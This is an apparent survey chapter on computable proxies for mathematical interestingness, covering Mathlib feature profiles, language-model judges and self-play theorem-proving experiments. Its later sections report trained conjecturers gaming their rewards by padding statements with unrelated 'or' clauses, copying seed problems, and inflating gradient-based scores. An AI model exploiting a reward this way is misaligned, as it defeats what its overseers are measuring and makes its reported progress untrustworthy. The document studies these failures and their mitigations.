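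| Names | its documentation calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" | 1,684 |

The records overlap very little. Only about a hundred of the 414 listed theorems are also main results, so Gangloff predicts each record separately.

For every theorem, he computed fifteen features that are available as soon as the theorem has a proof. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its novelty and the number of its hypotheses. Others describe the proof, such as the proof/statement ratio, the spread of subfields it draws on, and the dependency height, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. Together, these numbers form the theorem's profile. Gangloff converted each number to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, because proofs may simply be longer in analysis than in algebra. A logistic model then combines the features:

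log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₁₅φ₁₅.

Here p is the estimated chance that people singled out the theorem, each φ is a feature, and b and the weights w are fitted to the data. Gangloff always tested the model on files that he had not used to fit it.

He measured success by the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen theorem from a record above a randomly chosen one outside it. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. He compared theorems only with others in the same subfield and averaged the results over the subfields.

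### How the proxies rank existing theorems

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the wording to a language model | 0.491 | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Novelty compared with earlier results | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Later use, including compression gain | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof/statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results (dependency height) | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
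| Language-model judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Full profile | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Full profile and judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The proof/statement ratio carries information about what mathematicians value, ranking a main result above another theorem in 68.5% of pairs. Long routine computations therefore cannot be very common in Mathlib. Dependency height does somewhat better, and the full profile beats each feature used alone on all three records. Gangloff concludes that no single quantity, however well chosen, captures interest.

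Novelty barely helps to identify the theorems that mathematicians single out, and in two of the records those theorems tend to score lower on surprise than others. A listed theorem has more surprising wording than an unlisted one in only 30% of pairs, presumably because a language model has seen many versions of famous statements. The surprise score measures how unexpected the text is, not how doubtful the theorem seemed before its proof, so it gives only indirect evidence about proxies that reward surprising truths.

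Gangloff also tested how difficult a sample of 8,539 theorems was for a prover, a model with 7 billion parameters that had 32 attempts at each. It proved 38.1% of randomly chosen theorems at least once, but only 8.2% of those that people had singled out. A score that rewards theorems this prover can barely prove would therefore give zero to more than nine in ten of the theorems that mathematicians valued most. A stronger prover would prove more of them, but more of them would also be too easy for it to score well.

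Combining the judge's ratings with the profile improves on either alone, so the two contain partly different information. When the judge could also read the proof, it did about as well as the profile on main results and names, and 0.045 better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the body of results that people teach and survey, which no measurement of a statement or proof could supply.

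The profile depends heavily on formal proofs. Gangloff also took 384,000 results from 20,144 arXiv papers and tried to predict which ones the authors had stated in their introductions. The statement features reached an AUROC of only 0.529 and the proof features 0.626, compared with 0.669 for the judge. Proofs in ordinary papers leave most of their dependencies implicit, so a program has much less to measure. The comparison is also harder because a paper's authors already thought its other theorems worth stating.

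A good AUROC is limited evidence that a discovery program can safely select on a score, because AUROC measures the whole ranking and the program keeps only the top. Suppose that one in a thousand of the Mathlib theorems, about 237, were dull results that scored above everything else. They would take the first 237 places but lower the AUROC by at most 0.001. A program could also quite easily raise dependency height, the best single feature, by deriving a trivial consequence from a theorem, then another from that, since each step adds one to the height.

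### Definitions depend on later use

A profile that works for theorems does not work for definitions. Mathlib's file documentation singles out 2,735 of the 43,306 hand-written definitions as main definitions. Features available immediately predict this choice with an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.677 for later use and only 0.549 for the judge. When Gangloff applied weights fitted on theorems to the definitions, the AUROC was 0.522, close to chance.

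For theorems, by contrast, adding later use to the profile changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. Gangloff attributes this to people valuing theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible.

He then checked whether the form of a definition could at least predict how much people would use it. He took 7,577 definitions that existed on 1 July 2024 and tried to identify the 10% that are used most in the current version of Mathlib. The other features added nothing to a model that already included how often each definition was used in 2024.

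Gangloff therefore suggests that a program should keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. This is sensible, but a program that writes its own library can inflate the use of its definitions as easily as the use of its theorems. If it defined "numbers with exactly fourteen divisors", every dull theorem it proved about such numbers would count as another use of the definition.

### Picking the real theorem among close variants

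Ranking the contents of Mathlib exerts no optimisation pressure, because the theorems existed before the score. It is also easier than a discovery program's task, which constantly involves choosing among versions of the same idea and rarely between the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and a minor lemma. Gangloff's test with dull variants, which showed the limits of the language-model judge, is closer to that task.

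For each of 1,500 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote two variants of each kind below. The illustrative examples are based on the theorem that the square root of any prime is irrational.

| Kind of variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Specialisation | The square root of 7 is irrational. |
| Weakening | The square root of a prime is never a whole number. |
| Trivial variant | The square root of a prime, plus zero, is irrational. |
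| Generalisation | The k-th root of a prime is irrational for every k ≥ 2. |

Gangloff kept the variants that had a proof, except those that differed from the original only by unfolding definitions. This left 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each. Every candidate had a proof, so a score that only separated true statements from false ones could not pick out the real theorem.

| Method | Real theorem ranked first |
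|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% |
| Profile with weights fitted on Mathlib's main results | 28% |
| Language-model judge | 34% |
| Profile with weights fitted on variants of other theorems | 55% |
| Only the cues from the surrounding file | 54% |
| Profile fitted on variants, without those cues | 33% |

The judge's earlier figure of 45% is higher because it leaves out the trivial variants. On that basis, the best profile reaches 62%.

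The weights fitted on the whole library do poorly here, even though they rank existing theorems well. According to Gangloff, the main reason is statement length. Across Mathlib, important theorems tend to have longer statements than small lemmas, so the weights give longer statements higher scores. Within a group, however, the weakenings and generalisations are usually longer than the real theorem, so the weights favour the wrong candidate.

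Gangloff then fitted new weights for this task, using 5,502 pairs of a real theorem and a variant. These weights ranked the real theorem first in 55% of groups, well ahead of the judge. But nearly all of the success came from features that measure how improbable a statement is under a language model, given the preceding text in the file.

Somebody wrote that text to lead up to the theorem, so it makes the theorem look expected. To confirm this, Gangloff paired real theorems with lemmas from the same files. When a language model read the text before the theorem and then assessed both statements, the theorem was less surprising than the lemma in 70% of pairs. When the model read each statement after its own preceding text, the figure fell to 54%. A newly generated theorem has no such introduction, and if the program writes one, it can make any variant look expected.

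Without these cues, the profile ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. To test whether this gain reflected interestingness, Gangloff fitted the weights on all kinds of variants except one and tested them on the missing kind. He also removed the counts of arguments, because they reveal how the language model built a variant. The profile then ranked the real theorem above a weakening in 55% of pairs and above a generalisation in 56%, barely better than chance. It ranked the real theorem above a specialisation in only 16% of pairs.

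This last result probably arose because the model had learned from variants that were mostly longer and more complicated than the original. It could fit those examples by favouring simpler statements, and a specialisation is simpler than the original. Gangloff concludes that the weights capture patterns in how the language model wrote the variants, not what makes the real theorem preferable.

A score can thus rank existing theorems well and fail on generated ones. Mathematicians chose what went into Mathlib, and they seldom state separate theorems about the square roots of 7, 11 and 13. The library therefore contains few examples that could teach a model to reject such results. A discovery program does generate them, and its selection then depends on comparisons the data did not cover. This is extremal Goodhart, and it occurs here even though the generated theorems differ only slightly from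 familiar ones.

The number of variants matters too. Gangloff fitted the variant weights with a conditional logit model, which compares a real theorem only with the variants in its own group. In the simplest model of this type, all n variants are equally attractive and the real theorem is a times as attractive as each of them, so its chance of coming first is

a / (a + n).

If the judge's 34% came from groups with five variants, a would be about 2.6. With 100 variants, the chance of choosing the real theorem would fall to about 2.5%. A program that writes more variants would therefore choose the real theorem less often, even if the judge got no worse.

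The test is harsh in counting every choice of a variant as a mistake, because mathematicians do not always state a result in its best form. The theorem about k-th roots is arguably as good as the one about square roots, so ranking it first would not be a serious error. Choosing a specialisation is still a mistake, because specialisations follow immediately from the real theorem and contain less information.

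In another respect the test is lenient, because the language model was not optimising its variants to score well. Training would reward a conjecturer for finding whatever the profile overrates. The profile is still useful for coarser decisions. It ranked the real theorem above an ordinary lemma from the same file in about 60% of pairs, and the judge did so in 65%.

### Ratings of problems by people and models

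*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), a study of competition problems, found a similar gap between human-written and machine-written mathematics. The researchers recruited 63 people with college experience of mathematics through a crowdsourcing site. Each person thought about ten problems for at least a minute apiece, then rated how interesting and how difficult they were, from 0 to 100. The full set of 18 had eight problems from American school competitions, eight hand-written variants of these, and two controls, including "What is 28 + 13?". Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

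The researchers compared average ratings using R², the square of the correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The models' agreement with people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, while two random halves of the human group agreed with each other at 0.72. Some models therefore predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would. These figures are rough because there were so few problems. The 95% confidence interval for the human halves runs from 0.53 to 0.87. Including an obviously dull sum such as 28 + 13 also makes high agreement easier to reach.

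Many people distinguished interest from difficulty, and the R² between a person's two sets of ratings was 0.47 on average. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it was 0.9 or more, so their ratings of interest on this set of problems were almost ratings of difficulty. A discovery program that relied on such ratings might collect hard problems that people don't find interesting.

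Mishra and colleagues then had three models write 90 competition problems and removed the invalid ones by hand. Thirty new participants, who did not know where the problems came from, rated two of the five batches. They liked the problems reasonably well, with average ratings of about 59 to 63 for the three models. But the twelve models' ratings matched the human ratings poorly. The highest correlation was 0.336, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. On the human-written problems, the correlations had ranged from about 0.69 to 0.88. The models whose ratings best matched people's on those problems did not match them better on the machine-written ones.

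This does not prove that the models fail specifically on machine-written mathematics. The researchers had asked for interesting problems throughout, so the set probably contained fewer clear contrasts, and similar items are harder to rank. Still, the pattern matches Gangloff's test, despite different judges, different material and raters who had never seen the problems before.

The human ratings also have faults. One machine-written problem gives two pairs of linear equations and asks for the remainder on dividing d by i. As printed, the equations give d = 11.4 and i = 3, so the question hardly makes sense. Participants still rated it 75 out of 100 on average, the second-highest rating in its batch.

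### Is interestingness shared or personal?

If every mathematician valued something different, no single proxy could represent interest. Gangloff tested this by fitting one model to all three Mathlib records. The weights for each record are a shared set plus a deviation, and the fitting procedure keeps the deviation small unless the data require it. He then measured how much of a record's signal survives without its deviation:

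share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the record's own weights − 0.5).

For main results, the ratio is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for curated lists and 98% for names. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems that are new, have long proofs relative to their statements, depend on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields.

These percentages are somewhat inflated, because the shared weights were partly fitted on the record they then predict. Gangloff also ran a stricter test, training on one record and predicting another. By the same formula, weights trained on names keep about 73% of the signal for main results and 95% for curated lists. The other combinations fall between these figures, so the three records clearly have much in common but are not interchangeable.

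Weights fitted separately for each subfield, such as algebra or probability, predicted slightly worse than weights fitted on all subfields together, with losses of 0.010 to 0.026. Part of the reason is that each subfield has few labelled theorems, so small differences in taste could go unnoticed. But Gangloff found the same in about 30 arXiv subject categories, with far more data.

Individual authors have their own tastes. For 500 prolific authors, Gangloff split each author's papers in half and estimated from each half how the author's choices differed from everybody else's. The correlation between the halves was between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on the strength of the penalty on deviations, compared with about 0.01 for halves from two different authors. Adding an author's own taste to the shared weights improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

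The agreement also extends in part to Metamath, an older formal library with a different logic and community. Without refitting, Mathlib's shared weights predicted Metamath's list of 100 theorems almost as well as weights fitted on Metamath (AUROC 0.769 compared with 0.778). But they tended to rank results with descriptive names, such as the commutative law, below other theorems (AUROC 0.416). Such laws have short proofs near the foundations of the library, so a program guided by the shared weights would undervalue them.

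These findings all concern agreement about the features that Gangloff measured, and people may still disagree about elegance or importance in ways that proof lengths and dependencies do not reflect. Mishra and colleagues measured directly how much ratings of the same problem vary. They used the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of points that ratings in one group would have to move to match those in another. Two random halves of the human participants were 9.5 points apart. The closest model was 12.4 points from the people, and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. Most models did not reproduce the variety of human ratings, even when they predicted the average.

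Combining models brought their ratings closer to human ones. The best combination, of four models, was 9.07 points from the human ratings, about as close as another group of people. This is a reason to use several different models in a discovery program, since a single one would judge every result by the same narrow standard. Using several may not do much to keep dull results from scoring well, because models that disagree about ordinary problems could still overrate the same dull ones.

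### Whether being singled out means being interesting

The records show what people singled out, which is itself a proxy for what they found interesting. Gangloff discusses several ways the two can differ. People cite and name results by well-known authors more often than equally interesting results by others. A name usually goes to the first version of a theorem, even if somebody later finds a cleaner or more general one. Teachers choose some results because they are easy to present in class. Many papers cite a technical lemma because their proofs need it, not because anyone finds it interesting. Conversely, an interesting result can go unnoticed in a little-read paper.

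His main defence is that these distortions affect different records. Fame affects names and citations, priority affects names, and teaching affects curricula, but none of them determines which theorems a Mathlib contributor lists as the main results of a file. A pattern found in all the records is therefore unlikely to come from any one distortion. He also argues that much of the distortion only adds noise, because the features do not include a theorem's author or date and the language models are not given its name. This noise would lower the AUROCs without changing which theorems the weights favour. The exception is a distortion that correlates with a feature, for example if theorems chosen for teaching tend to have short statements.

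Gangloff, by contrast, counts historical importance as part of what he wants to measure. A theorem that settles an old question attracts attention because mathematicians have waited for it, and he thinks the wait makes the theorem more interesting to them.

The defence is strongest for main results. For lists and names, a famous statement can be familiar to a language model even when its name is hidden, and the low AUROCs for surprise, about 0.30 on both records, suggest that this happens. For main results the figure is 0.491, so familiarity contributes very little. But contributors often write a file's lemmas in order to prove its main theorem, which then has a greater dependency height than the lemmas almost by construction, so the weights may partly describe how people organise files.

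To check whether the scores merely reflect established reputations, Gangloff reconstructed Mathlib's curated lists as they stood on four dates from January 2024 to July 2025 and predicted which theorems curators would add afterwards. The profile reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. But most of the additions were classical results, such as Roth's theorem, which were famous long before anyone formalised them. Gangloff accepts that this is more a test of forecasting curation than of forecasting the course of research.

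A better check used 1,418 papers that appeared after the language models were released, so the models could not have been trained on them. The judge predicted which results authors put in their introductions slightly better than it had for older papers, with an AUROC of 0.702 compared with 0.674. Its success therefore does not depend on having memorised the papers. Other mathematicians' use of a result was harder to predict. For later citations of individual theorems, the profile and the judge together reached an AUROC of only 0.601.

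### Asking experts directly

Gangloff prefers records of what mathematicians chose to surveys, because surveys are small and the researcher chooses the question. But the records don't include the reasons for those choices, and he agrees that expert ratings of matched pairs of theorems would be a useful complement.

*Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti, 2024) proposes three surveys on what makes a geometric theorem interesting. In the first, experts list theorems they find interesting and theorems they don't, and explain why. The researchers use the answers to list the characteristics that make a theorem interesting. In the second, different experts judge theorems that have these characteristics to varying degrees. The third asks designers of theorem-generating programs how to produce such theorems.

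Quaresma and Graziani report in the programme of CADE, a 2025 conference on automated deduction, that mathematicians, educators and students had answered a survey asking them to name interesting theorems and say why they were interesting. According to Gangloff, Quaresma and Graziani's 2026 analysis identifies six dimensions of interestingness: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance.

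Some of these have rough counterparts in Gangloff's profile, such as dependency height for depth, but aesthetic value and historical relevance have none. Simplicity may conflict with the profile, which favours long proofs that rest on many earlier results. Mishra and colleagues found a similar preference for simplicity when they surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The three reasons contestants chose most often for finding a problem interesting included a simple and elegant statement and a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques. A good competition problem has to be solvable in an afternoon, whereas a library theorem is often valuable because it saves others a long proof, so the same score is unlikely to suit both.

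Quaresma and Graziani want to connect the experts' reasons to something a program can compute. They plan to have an automated prover prove every theorem in the survey by the same method, and then measure the structure of the proofs. Using one method removes differences due to human authors' styles of proof, which measurements of Mathlib cannot remove. A program would still have only a heuristic for interest. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it can produce interesting theorems. Their proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The result does not prevent a program from rating individual theorems, so the quality of such ratings remains a question for experiments. The planned second survey would be one such experiment, because its experts would judge theorems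 chosen for their characteristics, and not only theorems that were already famous.

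## Experiments that train a conjecturer on a proxy

Self-play in theorem proving gives the most direct evidence of what a conjecturer produces when training rewards it for a high score, which we cannot learn from mathematicians' past choices. In self-play, a conjecturer invents statements, a prover tries to prove them, and both learn from the results. Researchers built these systems to get better provers, so they mostly measured how many given problems the prover could solve. But they also looked at the invented statements, and in several cases these became worse as mathematics while the conjecturer's score went up.

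### How self-play works

A prover that learns by trial and error learns nothing from a hard problem if every attempt fails. In self-play, a conjecturer supplies easier problems, which it must make harder as the prover improves. The usual reward for the conjecturer is therefore the "barely provable" proxy, which favours statements that the prover solves sometimes but not always.

Minimo, the program described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), starts with only the axioms of a mathematical domain and a language model with random parameters. Its method of writing conjectures guarantees that they are well formed, so even the untrained model produces statements that a prover can attempt. STP, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, starts with language models already trained on a good deal of mathematics. Its conjecturer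 takes a theorem and writes a slightly harder statement.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that Minimo's conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper, and that STP needed hand-written filters to remove inelegant, artificially complicated statements.

### A long run with a Guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in more detail in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They trained for much longer than earlier studies had, and think this is why they saw the conjecturer degrade so clearly.

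The researchers used 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. They had filtered out problems that existing provers could disprove or easily prove. The prover and the conjecturer both began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to write Lean proofs.

In each round, the prover makes eight attempts at every problem. For each problem the prover has never solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related statement, and the prover makes eight attempts at that too. The prover then trains on its correct proofs, except those of problems it solved more than half the time.

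The solve-rate reward for an invented statement is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the prover's attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if s is 0 or among the highest 30% in that round. With eight attempts, a statement that the prover solves four times can earn 0.5, and one that it solves once earns 0.875, the highest possible value.

The Guide, a third copy of the model, also scores each statement. It rates relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the statement has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the Guide's score zero. Otherwise,

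Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

The conjecturer's reward is the solve-rate reward multiplied by the Guide's score. The table applies this to four invented statements.

| Statement | Attempts solved | Solve-rate reward | Guide score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and useful lemma (relevance 4) | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Several unrelated claims joined by "or" (relevance 4, complexity 4) | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
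| Clear but unrelated statement (relevance 1) | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Clear and very useful, but easy (relevance 5) | 8 of 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The solve-rate reward alone ranks the "or" statement above the useful lemma, and the Guide reverses that order. But the unrelated statement still earns two-thirds as much as the useful lemma, because the formula gives three points for tidiness alone.

After a long test run, Bailey and colleagues read the conjecturer's statements and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The detailed rules about "or" presumably date from this stage. The Guide's original model followed the required format only about half the time, so the team also trained it on 2,048 examples of well-formatted ratings that they had produced with GPT-4.1 mini.

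### Conclusions full of "or"

The researchers then repeated the experiment without the Guide. The share of invented statements with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the source problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those of the source problems. With the Guide, both figures stayed close to those of the source problems.

Bailey and colleagues do not analyse why statements with "or" received such high rewards, but a simple calculation suggests a reason. Suppose each claim the conjecturer can write has a 20% chance of being true. If it joins five unrelated claims with "or", the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8⁵, about 67%. The statement is then much more likely to have a proof, but the prover has to find out which claim to prove, so some of its attempts will probably fail. The solve-rate reward favours statements that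 the prover can prove, but not on every attempt.

Such a statement has little mathematical value. For example, "n(n + 1) is even, or n² + 3 is prime, or 7 divides n" is true for every whole number n, but it is weaker than its first part, which is already true for every n. A mathematician who could prove the first part would have no reason to add the others.

This is extremal Goodhart. At first the conjecturer wrote statements much like the ones people write, and for those an intermediate solve rate is a reasonable sign of a good exercise. Training then moved it towards statements for which an intermediate solve rate mostly reflects clutter. This also fits the cobra effect, since the researchers' own reward created the incentive to write cluttered statements.

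Bailey and colleagues place the change late in training, at about four million model outputs, when the conjecturer without a Guide began to produce far more statements of suitable difficulty. It then scored better on the proxy than the conjecturer with a Guide. A shorter experiment might not have revealed the problem.

### How much the clutter cost

The goal in this experiment was to solve more of the 3,323 problems. Bailey and colleagues tracked the cumulative solve rate, which is the share of problems that the prover has solved at least once. To estimate where each method would end up with unlimited training, they fitted the curve

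R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the number of model outputs so far, R₀ the initial solve rate and A the ceiling. The curve is halfway from R₀ to A when C equals C_mid, and B controls how quickly it approaches the ceiling.

| Method | Conjecturer reads an unsolved problem | Conjecturer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | ceiling of 67.1% |
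| No Guide | yes | yes | no | ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | worse than "no Guide", better than ordinary training |
| No target problem | no | yes | no | no better than ordinary training |
| Ordinary training | – | – | – | 59.5% solved after 4 million outputs |

The gap between the first two ceilings is 1.6 points, or about 53 problems. Bailey and colleagues are cautious about gaps under 1.1 points, because a single curve's fitted ceiling varied by about that much when they randomly dropped half of the data. If both ceilings vary independently by 1.1 points, their difference varies by 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6 points, as much as the gap itself.

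The prover trained with the Guide had solved more problems at every point in the run, which is better evidence that the Guide helped. This evidence is still weaker than it sounds, because an early lead in a cumulative count tends to persist. The Guide probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much.

Although most of the degenerate conjecturer's statements were cluttered, they helped the prover more than a frozen conjecturer's statements did, and more than having no invented statements. The degenerate conjecturer kept adapting, while the prover soon learned to solve most of what the frozen one wrote and had fewer and fewer statements to practise on.

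In the theory's terms, this looks like selection that stalls rather than selection that does harm. But the cumulative solve rate still counts a problem as solved if the prover can no longer solve it. If the clutter had made the prover worse, the curve would have flattened rather than fallen, so the experiment does not rule out the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw with reward models.

The variant without a target problem gave the worst result. Its conjecturer always received the same prompt, a request for an "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorem from a random area, and training rewarded only the solve rate. The conjecturer produced many statements that were difficult for the prover, but practising on them did not help the prover solve more of the 3,323 problems. This resembles the case in the tail theorems where strong selection leaves the goal at its unselected average,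 but the explanation here is simpler. The "no Guide" variant used the same reward and did well, so the difference must come from the target problem in the prompt. Rewarding the solve rate selects for difficulty, which helped only when the target problem kept the statements relevant.

The proxy can also stop working because the prover changes, even if the conjecturer hasn't over-optimised it. When Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, a different reinforcement-learning method, its attempts at each statement became nearly identical. It tended to solve a statement in all eight attempts or in none, and the solve-rate reward is zero in both cases. The conjecturer then had almost nothing to learn from, and the final solve rate was essentially the same as when the prover was trained with CISPO without any invented statements.

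With the right training method and the Guide, the prover had solved more of the problems after 6.3 million outputs than a model almost a hundred times its size solved with four attempts at each. It eventually solved nearly a tenth of the 1,346 problems that had never been solved with ordinary training.

Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 problems the prover solved. As the prover came closer to solving one of them, more of the statements invented for it were suitable for training. They note that this would happen if the statements were useful stepping stones, but it would also happen if the prover was just getting better at everything of that kind, so the pattern doesn't show which statements helped.

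### A conjecturer that copied its seeds

A prover may learn very different things from two statements with the same solve rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore tests a reward that estimates how much practice on a new statement would help the prover with a reference problem.

The estimate compares gradients. For a problem with a known solution, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most change its error on that problem. If two problems have similar gradients, practice on one should also help with the other. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

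For theorem proving, the researchers used the same 3,323 problems. The conjecturer received a "seed", a problem the prover had already solved, and the reference gradient came from the prover's own proof of the seed. This left an obvious shortcut, because the surest way to match the seed's gradient is to repeat the seed.

The conjecturer learned to copy its seeds. The researchers measured copying by token overlap, which is the number of distinct words and symbols that two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. By round 75, 96% of the statements eligible for the reward had an overlap of more than 0.8 with their seeds. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds except for changed names and spacing, compared with 0.3% under the solve-rate reward.

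Here again, a proxy scored high without its usual cause. Similar gradients normally indicate that two theorems require the same skills, but these gradients were similar because the two theorems were the same. The conjecturer in Bailey and colleagues' experiment had much less to gain from copying, because it worked from unsolved problems. An exact copy of a problem that the prover cannot solve has a solve rate of zero and receives no reward.

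To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor equal to 1 minus the overlap. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 then receives a reward of 0.095, while a new statement with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 receives 0.28. The share of copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

The novelty factor compares wording, so renaming variables can lower the overlap without changing the mathematics. At round 40, 1.5% of the statements had an overlap above 0.8 as written, but 4.5% had an overlap of at least 0.9 after the researchers standardised the names. The pattern was similar under the solve-rate reward (0.5% and 2.5%), which gave the conjecturer no reason to hide copies. These figures therefore show that the weakness exists, but not that training had begun to exploit it.

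The next table compares the rewards by the average number of extra problems solved between rounds 15 and 115, relative to the solve-rate reward.

| Reward | Copies at round 115 | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Gradient similarity × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

After 150 rounds, the combined reward had led to 2,031 solved problems, compared with 2,010 for the solve-rate reward. The researchers ran each method only once, so differences of this size could be luck. The difference in computation was larger, as the combined reward reached 2,010 problems with 40% fewer GPU-hours.

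Rewarding novelty alone eliminated copying, but the prover solved fewer problems than it did with the solve-rate reward. A conjecturer can easily write something different from its seed without writing anything useful. More surprisingly, the prover seems to have done no worse with the conjecturer that mostly copied than with the one trained on the solve-rate reward. As with the "or" statements, output that looks terrible to a reader did little visible damage to performance on the measured goal.

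### A score that rose too far

*CompassPlay* also includes an experiment in which performance on the goal could fall. A single language model invented and solved programming tasks, and the researchers repeatedly tested it on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks. The reference gradient came from a pool of 128 problems set aside for this purpose, which the researchers refreshed every 25 steps. These problems did not appear in the conjecturer's prompts, so it had no seed problem to copy.

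They compared the cosine with the inner product, a simpler measure that also grows with the size of the gradients, so a task can raise it with a larger gradient that is no better aligned. With the inner product as the reward, the model did better on mathematics for much of the run than it did with the cosine, but its accuracy on both coding and mathematics peaked partway through and then declined. With the cosine, accuracy was highest at the end. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine led by 58.3% to 56.0% on coding and 48.1% to 45.2% on mathematics.

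This result is the closest match in these experiments to the rise and fall that the theory describes. It is suggestive at best, because each method was run only once and accuracy fluctuated from test to test. The exploitable part of the score, the size of the gradient, was known in advance, and removing it appears to have worked.

The solve-rate reward had mixed results in other runs on the same programming tasks. Compared with a run that trained only the solving role, it raised average coding accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9%. On mathematics, accuracy was 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it. The reward seems to have helped with the kind of task the model invented, but not with mathematics, which is less similar to those tasks.

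### Rewarding diversity

In Chen and Li's mathematical model, theorems are points in a graph, and an edge joins two theorems only if every prover of a given type would have nearly the same success rate on both. Equal difficulty is not enough, because a prover that is good at geometry would do better on a geometry theorem than on an equally hard theorem in algebra.

In this picture, a simple conjecturer moves at random from a theorem to one of its neighbours. Chen and Li prove that, if the graph is well connected and some assumptions about training hold, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They point out that this may not be much of an achievement, because the new theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic.

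They therefore want the theorems the prover can prove to be spread out, and they count the theorems that lie within τ steps of one it can already prove. If two provers can prove the same number of theorems, but the first prover's come from a single cluster and the second's from several, the second has more theorems within τ steps.

A conjecturer cannot calculate this count directly, so Chen and Li give it a proxy. Start from a theorem drawn from the training distribution D, take τ random steps, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. The diversity of D is

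Div(D) = 1 / Σ q(x)² / π(x),

where the sum is over all theorems x and π(x) corrects for the fact that a random walk visits well-connected theorems more often. If π(x) is 1 for every theorem, the formula gives the effective number of theorems that the walk reaches. Suppose D consists of ten theorems. If all ten walks spread evenly over the same 20 theorems, the diversity is 20. If each walk spreads over its own 20, the diversity is 200.

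Chen and Li prove that high diversity guarantees that many theorems lie within τ steps of the prover's knowledge. Their improved conjecturer spreads its choices over the neighbours of each theorem to maximise this number. It estimates the overlap between two neighbours using a learned map that places theorems close together if random walks from them tend to meet.

The measure would probably handle a flood of near-copies well, since walks from copies of one theorem cover the same part of the graph. It is less clear whether it would prevent long "or" statements, because statements that each combine claims from different areas might be far enough apart in the graph to count as diverse. A learned map also makes mistakes, and a conjecturer trained on the score could drift towards statements that the map misplaces.

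Even a perfect measure of diversity would be a poor measure of interest on its own, because a thousand unrelated curiosities would score higher than a thousand theorems that build a single deep theory.

### The proof/statement ratio and library compression

Patel, Rammal, Hayat, Munos and Kempe explicitly aim for interest in *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (2026). According to Gangloff, they use the proof/statement ratio as their only criterion and check it against how much a theorem helps to compress the library. This check is worthwhile because a theorem that shortens many other proofs is useful in a way that a long computation usually is not.

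It is not an independent check, however, because both quantities tend to rise with the length of a theorem's proof and fall with the length of its statement. They will therefore agree to some extent whatever the theorem is about. For example, padding the proof of a theorem that several later proofs use raises both scores without making the theorem any better.

The ratio's agreement with compression therefore gives some reason to use the ratio for ranking theorems with natural proofs, but little evidence of what would happen if a conjecturer trained on it. The known counterexamples, such as routine computations, would still score well on the ratio. They would score badly on compression only if no later proof used them, and a program that writes its own library can add proofs that do.

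Gangloff adds that Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio does not capture whether a result connects distant areas of mathematics. He tested whether measuring this distance would help predict which Mathlib theorems people had singled out. He tried two measures, one based on how rarely Mathlib uses two subfields together and the other on how rarely papers belong to both. Neither improved on a profile that already included the number and balance of subfields a proof draws on.

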